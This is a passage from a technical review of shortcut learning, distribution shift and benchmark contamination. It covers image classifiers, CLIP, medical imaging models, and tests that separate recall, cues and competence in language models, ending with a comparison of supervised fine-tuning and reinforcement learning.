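The line explained 99.6% of the variation for ImageNetV2 and 98.4% for FMoW. Miller and colleagues checked five cases, and in each, training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing the training settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

They show in a simple model how such a line can arise. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu / \sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$ before the shift. Substituting the new values gives

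$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

If $\Delta$ is unrelated to $\theta$, the last term is typically of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ and vanishes in high dimensions. All classifiers then lie on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 84% accuracy before the shift drops to 76% after it, and one with 98% drops to 92%.

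The condition on $\Delta$ fails when the shift reverses a shortcut. On Waterbirds, the data shift along the direction that biased networks rely on, so the last term is large for them and small for robust networks. In the idealised table at the start, two rules that tied on the training mix differed by 45 points on the balanced test set.

Miller and colleagues found almost the same spread in Camelyon17. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Stronger data augmentation reduced it, which would make sense if some networks relied on how each hospital stains its tissue, but the variation alone doesn't prove that they did. Miller and colleagues also explored another possible explanation, that images from the same slide or hospital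 are very similar, so a test set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

The line also fit poorly for some artificial distortions. It explained only 44% of the variation when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, but 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The theory predicts this better fit.

A good fit doesn't show that networks are free of shortcuts, because networks that all relied on the same shortcut to the same degree would also fit well. Miller and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 and its later reproduction, CIFAR-10.2. The networks needed no retraining because CIFAR-10's classes also occur in ImageNet, so their training didn't favour CIFAR-10 over the reproduction. They still did worse on CIFAR-10.2, but their accuracy dropped less than that of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Some of the drop therefore seems to come from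 harder images, and some from what networks learn by training on one particular dataset.

### Effective robustness

If better networks do better on everything, higher accuracy on shifted data is no evidence of robustness in itself. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure how far a network lies above the line. Let $\beta(x)$ now be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with ordinary accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of network $f$ is

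$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

The most accurate network in their collection, a large one that had also learned from 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet and 80.8% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 79.7% for a network that good, so

$$\rho = 80.8 - 79.7 = 1.1 \text{ points.}$$

The network still lost 7.5 points under the shift, against an expected 8.6.

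Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet networks in this way. Methods designed for robustness, such as training on distorted or adversarial images, rarely raised $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 and similar test sets. Robustness to artificial distortions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The 204 included the two networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images. The one trained only on repainted images had an effective robustness of 1.4 points, but its ordinary accuracy was much lower. The one fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet had none ($-0.04$). Relying on shape evidently does not make a network robust to every natural shift.

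Only larger and more diverse training sets helped across several shifts, and they didn't always help. For example, a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million extra images had an effective robustness of $-0.23$ points. Training on random subsets of ImageNet also left $\rho$ unchanged, so the number of images can't explain the benefit, at least up to the size of ImageNet.

### What CLIP learned and what it had seen

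OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web to match each image with its caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class and picks the closest match, without any training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that this "zero-shot" use shrank the gap between accuracy on ordinary and shifted images by up to 75%. The paper's explanation is that a network can't exploit patterns specific to a dataset it never trained on.

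This reasoning seems sound for quirks of ImageNet, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts common across the web. CLIP's training images may also have included many sketches and paintings, in which case ImageNet-Sketch was hardly a shift for CLIP.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested what made CLIP more robust. CLIP differed from earlier networks in the size and source of its data, in learning from captions, in using text prompts at test time and in its loss function. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on these images with their captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet networks, so captions alone did not make the network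 more robust.

In the opposite experiment, Fang and colleagues took 15 million captioned images from another collection, searched the captions for class names and discarded the text. An ordinary approach without a language model could then match CLIP training on the same images. They conclude that the diversity of the training images explains almost all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions helped only because they made it easy to gather such images. However, their caption-trained networks reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the comparison provides little direct evidence about networks as accurate as OpenAI's.

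Diverse data might help by forcing a network to learn features that work in any style, or simply by including the test conditions. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was not robust to artificial distortions or adversarial attacks, and suggests that overlap between training and test data may account for part of its robustness to natural shifts.

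In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap directly by retraining CLIP on parts of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They removed the images most similar to the shifted test sets until the rest were no more similar to those sets than ImageNet's training images are. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images can't be the main reason CLIP generalizes well.

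Their next paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed whole styles instead. They split LAION into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings and paintings, and trained separate networks on each. A significant portion of CLIP's performance on a style depended on having seen that style in training. The two results are consistent if a network needs some drawings to learn how drawings work, but those drawings don't have to closely resemble the test images. The first experiment left many of these less similar drawings in the training set.

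CLIP also has its own shortcuts. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, point out that researchers had designed the usual test sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. They sorted animal photographs by background and, for each species, looked for a common background and an uncommon one on which a CLIP model was much less accurate. The model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but only about 71% of those on grass. Other CLIP models showed similar drops, while ImageNet networks were much less affected.

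This doesn't mean that ImageNet networks rely less on backgrounds in general. Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds because a CLIP model failed on them, which puts CLIP models at a disadvantage. The reverse happened with ImageNet-A, whose images were selected using a ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues found that networks slightly better than that ResNet-50 gained at least eight points on ImageNet-A for every point gained on ImageNet. But CLIP models that weren't used to choose the backgrounds also did worse on uncommon ones, so they do share the weakness. Larger models and cleaner training data reduced it. The *SpurLens* results mentioned at the start show a similar weakness in newer models that combine images with text.

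### Medical images

Medical training data often come from a few hospitals, and a network can use the hospital itself as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one chosen at random from those without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

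About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Predicting pneumonia from an image's source alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from them but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Another network correctly identified which of the two training sources an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

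Zech and colleagues then drew training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as on new images from the training sources. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one source, the network's score on those sources rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is much stronger evidence for a shortcut than a drop in performance at a new hospital, because only the correlation between hospital and disease had changed.

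The problem was even more extreme during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many researchers took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, trained networks on such data. The AUC was about 0.99 on new images from the same collections but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. The networks relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as text markers on the X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result at a new hospital doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the shortcut may hold there too.

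Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed the field in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19*. They found 2,212 studies from the first months of the pandemic, of which 62 passed their quality screening. They judged none of the models in those 62 studies fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. In some studies, the healthy comparison images came from young children, so a network could have scored well by telling adults from children.

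Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several remedies. In one task, models detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In another, they detected drusen (small deposits under the retina) in eye scans, and the shortcut was a filter that imitates scanner noise. Müller and Berens selected training images so that shortcut and disease matched in 95% of cases, then tested on images where the two matched in only 5%.

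Most remedies split the representation into one part for the disease and another for the shortcut, and penalised statistical dependence between the parts, using measures such as distance correlation or mutual information. An adversarial method, similar to the one Gerigk and colleagues used on robots, kept a single representation. The rebalancing method repeated examples from the rare combinations of disease and shortcut.

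The table gives AUC as a percentage. The "readable" columns show how often a nearest-neighbour classifier could recover the shortcut from the part of the representation meant for the disease. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | X-rays, original test set | X-rays, reversed | Sex readable | Eye scans, reversed | Filter readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 | 46 | 85% | 74 | 84% |
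| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 67% | 90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 83 | 64 | 69% | 93 | 76% |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 76% | 88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 54% | 98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 52% | 97 | 53% |

Ordinary training gave a mediocre but not alarming score on the original X-ray test set, but did worse than guessing on the reversed set. Rebalancing alone did almost as well on the reversed set as the best combinations, although the network still encoded some information about sex, much as a refitted Waterbirds network can still encode the background. On the eye scans, the methods that removed information about the filter from the disease part of the representation also scored highest. The representation had only four numbers, two for each part, so the result may not hold for networks with hundreds.

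The remedies helped most when the correlation was extreme. In a third task, which used handwritten digits, they brought no substantial gain until the match in training exceeded 85%. At 98%, the best remedies added 25 to 30 points.

All of these remedies require someone to name the shortcut. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, argue that hospitals often can't do this in advance. During the pandemic, for example, the patient groups that mattered changed with new variants and vaccination. They prove that group DRO doesn't generally protect a group missing from its list. Any dataset has at least one group for which, if it is left off the list, either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution performs worse on the missing group than ordinary training does.

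Their own method looks for directions in a trained network's representation where its mistakes concentrate, and corrects the network's outputs only along those directions. Without group labels, it raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points on intensive-care records but by only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients, where ordinary training already reached 93.3%.

### Does scale solve the problem?

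Some alignment researchers doubt that even larger models trained on even more diverse data would stop relying on shortcuts altogether, even if diverse data made CLIP more robust. They argue that ordinary training on a fixed dataset can leave a model causally confused, meaning that it mistakes correlation for causation.

Their argument starts from factors that the data don't record. Let $s$ be a cue, $y$ the outcome and $z$ an unrecorded factor that affects how the two relate. A model that sees only $s$ minimises its average loss by predicting

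$$P(y \mid s) = \sum_z P(y \mid s, z)\,P(z \mid s)$$

which depends on how common each value of $z$ was in training.

Suppose some hospitals use portable X-ray machines only for patients too ill to move, and 60% of their portable images show pneumonia. Other hospitals use them for everyone, and 10% of their portable images show pneumonia. If half of the portable images in training come from each kind of hospital, the best prediction from the machine alone is 35%, which is wrong for both kinds. Collecting ten times as many images in the same proportions leaves it at 35%. Adding data from more kinds of hospital would change the average but wouldn't make it right for any particular hospital. The model needs either information about which hospital each image came from or training data with the same mix of hospitals as where it will be used.

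The second step of the argument is that people may later use a system trained for prediction to choose actions, and those actions can break the correlations it learned. The use of a portable machine may predict pneumonia well, but moving a patient to a different machine will not cure the pneumonia. The system's actions can also create new conditions faster than anyone can retrain it.

A large network that can infer the unrecorded factor still has no rule for a new hospital. Zech and colleagues' network could tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, so in principle it could learn a separate rule for each familiar one. But in their study, information about the hospital harmed the network's performance.

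A second objection is that, with enough data, compression should favour an accurate account of causes, because one such account can explain many shallow patterns that would each take up some of a model's capacity. The modular-addition network described earlier did replace stored answers with a general mechanism. But in the linear theory, the shortcut with stored exceptions often took less capacity than the core rule, so which one compression favours depends on the data. When an outcome remains uncertain given everything the model can see, an unreliable cue also lowers the training loss, and compression gives no reason to drop it.

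The reply most specific to language models is that their training text is full of explicit knowledge about causes, such as that the moon causes tides and that correlation isn't causation. People also learn most of their science from books rather than from experiments. Doubters answer that a model may repeat such knowledge without using it in its own predictions, and that success on familiar kinds of problem doesn't show it can reason reliably about new ones. Children can also drop things and see what happens. The disagreement is partly empirical, and further training in which a model acts and observes the results could give it similar experience.

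The doubters regard fine-tuning as the most important open question. If a pretrained model already represents the core feature, a little further training might be enough to make its answers depend on that feature. The refitting experiments on Waterbirds support this, but they relied on balanced data for a known shortcut. A model trained on much of the web may have thousands of shortcuts that nobody has looked for. Fine-tuning can also do harm. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and colleagues in which the effective robustness of pretrained models fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

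My reading of the evidence on images is that scale reduces the problem without removing it.

### When the training data are secret

OpenAI did not publish CLIP's 400 million training images, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues had to retrain the model on LAION. When a model's training data is undisclosed, it isn't clear what counts as a distribution shift. High accuracy on sketches could mean that the model learned features that work across styles, or that it trained on millions of sketches.

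Effective robustness doesn't resolve this, because its baseline comes from networks trained on ImageNet, where the training data resembles ImageNet test images but not sketches. A web-trained model's data may include plenty of both, or differ about equally from both. The model can then lie far above the baseline without being any better at handling new conditions. Comparing commercial models doesn't help much either, because they usually differ in size, data and training method at once.

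Researchers without access to a model's training data can still test how it responds to changed inputs. Showing it the same polar bear on snow and then on grass shows whether the background affects its answer, whatever it was trained on. To find out why the background has an effect, or whether a correct answer depended on a particular training image, researchers need the training data and the means to retrain the model without some of the images. The same limits apply to language models, whose training text may include the benchmark questions.

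## Telling recall from shortcuts in language models

A language model can score well on a benchmark because its training text contained the questions, because the wording of the questions reveals the answers, or because it can do the task. In MultiNLI, for example, each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Given the premise "The museum closed its east wing in March" and the hypothesis "The east wing never closed", a model could answer "contradiction" because it has seen this pair with its label, because hypotheses containing "never" are usually contradictions, or because it has compared the two sentences.

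Recall is example-level memorisation, whereas relying on a cue such as the word "never" is a shortcut. The most direct test for recall, the memorisation score, requires retraining the model without the item, which is rarely practical for a large language model. Researchers instead compare the model's performance on seen, unseen and altered items. The table shows the expected results for three idealised models, assuming that the cue always gives the right answer on items that contain it.

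| Source of the answer | Seen items | New items, same cues | New items, no cues | Essential words removed, cues kept | Facts changed so that the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Right | Guess | Guess | Right, if the rest still identifies a seen item | Wrong (gives the old answer) |
| Cues | Right | Right | Guess | Right | Right only if the cue changes too |
| Competence | Right | Right | Right | Guess | Right |

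When researchers remove the words needed to work out an answer, success is the suspicious result.

### Removing words and shuffling them

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, used such tests to separate recall from cues. They tested eight language models and several older, smaller networks fine-tuned for the task, mainly on MultiNLI (MNLI for short) and ANLI. The writers of ANLI's hypotheses had instructions to fool strong models, which left fewer cues in the wording. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis altered the test items in four ways:

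- removing every word of one class, such as all nouns or all verbs;
- keeping only certain classes, such as nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "never" and other function words;
- cutting each text into pieces of one, two or three words and shuffling them;
- removing the premise altogether.

To compare models with different starting accuracies, they calculated how much of a model's performance above chance survives the change. With $s_{\text{clean}}$ for accuracy on intact items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ for accuracy on altered ones and $c$ for the accuracy of guessing,

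$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

RoBERTa, one of the older networks, scored 87.8% on intact MNLI items and 72.8% on the same items without nouns. Guessing among three labels gives 33.3%, so

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} = 72$$

The network kept 72% of its above-chance performance on sentences with no nouns, many of which people find difficult or impossible to label.

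| System | MNLI, intact | MNLI, $R$ without nouns | ANLI, intact | ANLI, $R$ without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
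| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models differ more than fourfold in size and kept nearly the same share on MNLI. Shuffling single words gave the same contrast. The four models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran themselves kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and at most 18% on ANLI.

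The contrast fits the idea that MNLI contains more cues, but the two benchmarks also differ in content. With only numbers removed, the same four models kept at least 96% on MNLI but 65% to 71% on ANLI. ANLI items evidently depend more on specific facts, so removing nouns might reduce performance more there even if neither benchmark had any cues.

### Correcting for answer bias

Altered text can also push a model towards one answer regardless of the item. When the text had no nouns, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI items, compared with 63% for the intact text.

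Raw accuracy doesn't distinguish a general preference for one answer from lost information. Suppose removing the nouns adds three points to the score for "neutral" on every item. The model may then answer "neutral" throughout and be right a third of the time, even if its score for "contradiction" is still higher on real contradictions than on other items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtracted each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest-scoring answer for each item. This correction doesn't require knowing the correct labels, but it works best when they are about equally common, because it would also remove a justified preference for a common label.

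The correction can change the conclusion. On MNLI without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy and 49% after correction. Mistral Large 3 returned answers without scores, so its 36% could not be corrected. Without that figure, the lowest on MNLI among systems that answer directly would be 47%.

### Looking for the items in the training text

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognised its items even without their nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked in three ways for contamination, which occurs when test items appear in the training data.

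The researchers first hid one word of an item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. On tasks with two sentences, the model recovered the exact word 43% to 70% of the time, but the word often appeared in the other sentence, where the model could copy it instead of recalling it. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%, and no benchmark stood out.

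They also measured the probability a model assigns to the rarest words in an item, which should be higher if the text was in its training data. OLMo 3 32B assigned these words the highest probability in the first two rounds of ANLI. Those rounds use passages from Wikipedia, so the result may only reflect training on the source text.

The third check was possible because the developers of OLMo publish its pretraining data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of that data for 13-word sequences from each item. They found matches for 72% and 71% of the premises in the first two rounds of ANLI, but only 21% of those in MNLI. Long hypotheses were rare in both benchmarks (18 of 448 in MNLI). If familiar text made models robust, the models should have done better on ANLI than on MNLI, but they did worse.

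They then compared items whose premises appeared in the data with items whose premises did not, for four models, four test sets and five kinds of alteration. Of the 80 differences, seven were statistically distinguishable from zero, some positive and some negative. Chance alone would produce about four if the comparisons were independent. This is good evidence that having the premise in the data doesn't help the models. It is weaker evidence about recall of the answers, because a premise without its hypothesis and label doesn't reveal the answer, and too few hypotheses appeared in the data to compare separately. The search also misses paraphrased copies.

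*Generalization vs Memorization* (Antoniades, Wang and colleagues, 2024) likewise traces language models' capabilities to their pretraining data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) cites it among studies suggesting that language models overfit more on simple, knowledge-intensive tasks and generalise more on complex reasoning. Researchers can trace a model's outputs as well as test items. If a long answer matches a training document word for word, the model probably recalled it. Without a match, the model did not copy the answer verbatim, but it may still have paraphrased training text. A short match is weak evidence of recall, since ordinary phrases appear in any large corpus.

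### Items that no model had seen

Because tracing leaves these gaps, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also wrote new items. They took premises from Wikipedia text dated after 1 September 2026 and dropped any with a 13-word sequence found in the OLMo data. Two language models outside the test wrote the hypotheses in two styles. For one style, the researchers gave the models MNLI's instructions and examples from its training set. For the other, they told the models to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only pairs whose labels matched that answer.

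This left 368 items: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 with no known cues, and 52 that paired the first and current versions of sentences from new Wikipedia articles. The table gives the range across models for the two written styles.

| | MNLI style | Without known cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact items | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| $R$ without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| $R$ with only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

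With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the other items. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the other items. Recall can't explain either result, since no model had seen the items. Cues explain both, because function words such as "not" remain when the nouns are removed but not when only nouns and verbs are left.

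Some of the individual differences are small, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 53% kept on one style and 49% on the other, which is well within the noise for about 150 items per style. The agreement between the eight models is more convincing, although their results aren't independent because they all answered the same items. The new items may also exaggerate the effect, because a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right on 65.5% of the MNLI-style items, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself. Most items had only one human label, and hypotheses without cues tended to be longer.

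On MNLI itself, the evidence that models use cues varies by model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis called an item easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right. Removing the nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's score by 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones, but lowered GPT-4o's by 9.2 points more on easy items. They don't know why the commercial models differed here, and can't rule out that some of them had memorised MNLI.

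These results don't show that the models rely on cues when the text is intact. The models scored at least 93% on items without the known cues, so they can evidently compare two sentences. A competent model might fall back on cues only when the nouns it needs are missing. A high score on ordinary MNLI therefore doesn't prove either competence or the use of a shortcut.

A model can also answer from knowledge of the world. In BioASQ, models answer biomedical questions using supplied evidence passages. When the passages were removed, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, although a classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer. The models probably knew the biology already. Answering from such knowledge differs from recalling a test item or using a shortcut in the wording, but it can look like either in a deletion test.

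### The one model that reasoned first

Grok 4.7, which writes out reasoning before it answers, was the only system in the comparison to keep nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI (38% and 43%). One model tested on 400 items per task can't establish that reasoning removes the contrast. Grok's accuracy on MNLI without nouns was about 50%, with a sampling error of roughly five points either way, which corresponds to 13 points of $R$. Its scores also lack the correction for answer bias. Mistral Large 3 is the fairest comparison because it too has only raw scores. Its gap of 13 points between the benchmarks is not clearly different from Grok's gap of 5.

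Grok can't run without reasoning, so nobody could compare it in both modes. On the new items, it followed the same pattern as the other models, keeping 50% without nouns on items in MNLI's style and 42% on items without cues.

### Changing the numbers in a problem

In mathematics, researchers can change the facts in a question and compute the new answer exactly. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested models on symbolic variants of problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, to see whether high scores reflected stable reasoning. To make such variants, people often had to write a template for each problem. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated this work in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*.

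One example is a problem about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. A language model first writes the solution as a formula, and code checks that it gives the known answer, $48 + 48/2 = 72$. The language model then proposes new values, here 30 friends and "a fifth as many", and code computes the new answer, $30 + 30/5 = 36$. Finally, the language model lists the phrases to change, code replaces them, and an automatic audit discards doubtful results. A tested model that had only stored the original answer would still output 72 for the new problem.

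Barker and colleagues started from 1,885 GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS (120B) had solved, and 732 altered versions passed the audit. They report each model's drop from 100%, but only GPT-OSS had solved all the originals, so the last column gives a fairer estimate. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, solved 1,659 problems in the full test, so it solved at most 88.0% of the 1,885. If the 732 retained problems are typical of that set, its drop is at most 7.4 points.

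| Model | Original GSM8K | Altered problems | Reported drop | Largest drop allowed by the original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 | 7.4 |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 | 12.1 |

The retained problems may be easier than average, so the real drops for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma4 could be larger than estimated. Even the drop for GPT-OSS could be partly a selection effect, because a model that solved a problem once may fail on a second attempt with the same numbers. On two benchmarks of shorter problems, all three models solved between 96.6% and 100% of the altered versions.

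Accuracy may also have dropped because the altered problems are harder or badly worded. Barker and colleagues limited extra difficulty by keeping the numbers small and preserving the formula. Ambiguity is a bigger worry, because only 39% of the GSM8K problems survived the generation and audit, and the mostly automatic checks could have missed subtle errors. If one altered problem in twenty had a wrong answer key, that alone would account for five points of GPT-OSS's twelve-point drop. Having people solve both versions would help settle this, as would counting how often a model's wrong answer matches the original problem's answer, since recall predicts that particular error and an arithmetic slip doesn't.

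The same reply is weaker against deletion tests, where a correct answer is the suspicious result, because making a question harder or ambiguous can't explain why a model still gets it right.

None of the three models Barker and colleagues tested was among the leading systems of 2026, so their results can't show whether those systems fail in the same way.

### Learning the question generator

One study of program-generated questions does include newer models. CLADDER, a benchmark released in 2023, fills templates with variables, a causal graph and probabilities, then asks a yes-or-no question about cause and effect. Because the program can always produce new questions, remembering old ones should not help. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that a model can still learn patterns in how the program generates questions.

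Many of CLADDER's questions state the probability of an outcome without a treatment, then with it, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the causal graph. For another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "does X affect Y" or "does X not affect Y". Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier, on features such as question length, certain key phrases and the order of the numbers, and it was right 87% of the time.

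GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model Clarke and colleagues tested, scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.5% with it. When they deleted the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities lowered accuracy more, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above guessing, even though the questions no longer contained enough information to calculate the answers.

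They conclude that the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from public copies of CLADDER. This is plausible, because four open models that had probably seen little or none of the data scored between 52% and 64%, and each exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples. GPT-5.5 also did equally well on published and newly generated questions, as expected if it had learned patterns instead of memorising individual questions.

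But other explanations fit some of these results. A competent reader could often guess a missing graph from the variable names and the remaining probabilities. World knowledge may also reveal the direction of an effect, as it probably did on BioASQ. The models don't reliably use even the easiest cue. On the questions whose answer depends only on the wording, the random forest scored 100%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7% with reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 76.3% to 91.7%, and exposure to CLADDER alone can't explain a gain within the same model.

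Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, an independent benchmark with similar questions. Every commercial model they tested on it, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about chance. Such uniform scores could reflect a complete failure to generalise, or they could come from the prompt, which allowed only a one-word answer. A model that always answers "yes" gets 50% on a balanced test, so answer bias would need checking first. The random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1% on CounterBench. If the commercial models had learned the same simple patterns, they should also have scored well above chance.

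The strongest sign of brittleness comes from an older model, GPT-5.2. On one question, it was right in all 100 runs, but it was almost always wrong once the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", a change that doesn't affect the probabilities. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, even with no words removed. These failures show that its answers depended on incidental wording, but single deletions aren't enough to identify the rule it was following.

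### Imitation and reward

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL), or both. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. In RL, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Chu and colleagues tested which method generalises better when the rules change, using an automatic checker to assign the RL rewards.

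In Chu and colleagues' card game, a model has to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but at test time the instructions stated that they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Chu and colleagues also changed the colour of the cards and the city to be navigated. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with both methods, using the same amount of computation for each and starting from the same model, which had already had some SFT.

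| Task | Change at test | Starting point | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | Card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images | Card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text | Type of direction | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | Type of direction | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images | Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images | City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

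RL improved performance in every row, and SFT lowered it. The paper's title attributes the drop to memorisation, which the paper defines as reproducing near-exact copies of training examples. But these tests don't measure copying. Counting a king as 10 is a general rule that works on new hands until the card values change, so a model that still does this after the change has learned a shortcut. The 1.3% result in navigation probably has a similar cause, which is that the model still gives compass directions.

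Without the initial SFT, every RL run failed because the base model didn't follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. RL also couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT. RL gained 5.99 points on the changed card rule when the model could revise its answer over ten rounds of checking, compared with 0.48 points for a single round.

Later papers attribute much of SFT's weakness to its training data. If the instructions always say that a king counts as 10, a model can fit the training data without reading them. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that varying the prompts stops models from relying on this shortcut. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped models with harder versions of a task, and combining the two methods matched or beat RL on their benchmarks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons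 did not separate the effects of optimisation, data and model ability. For models that combine images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap with RL by filtering the training data.

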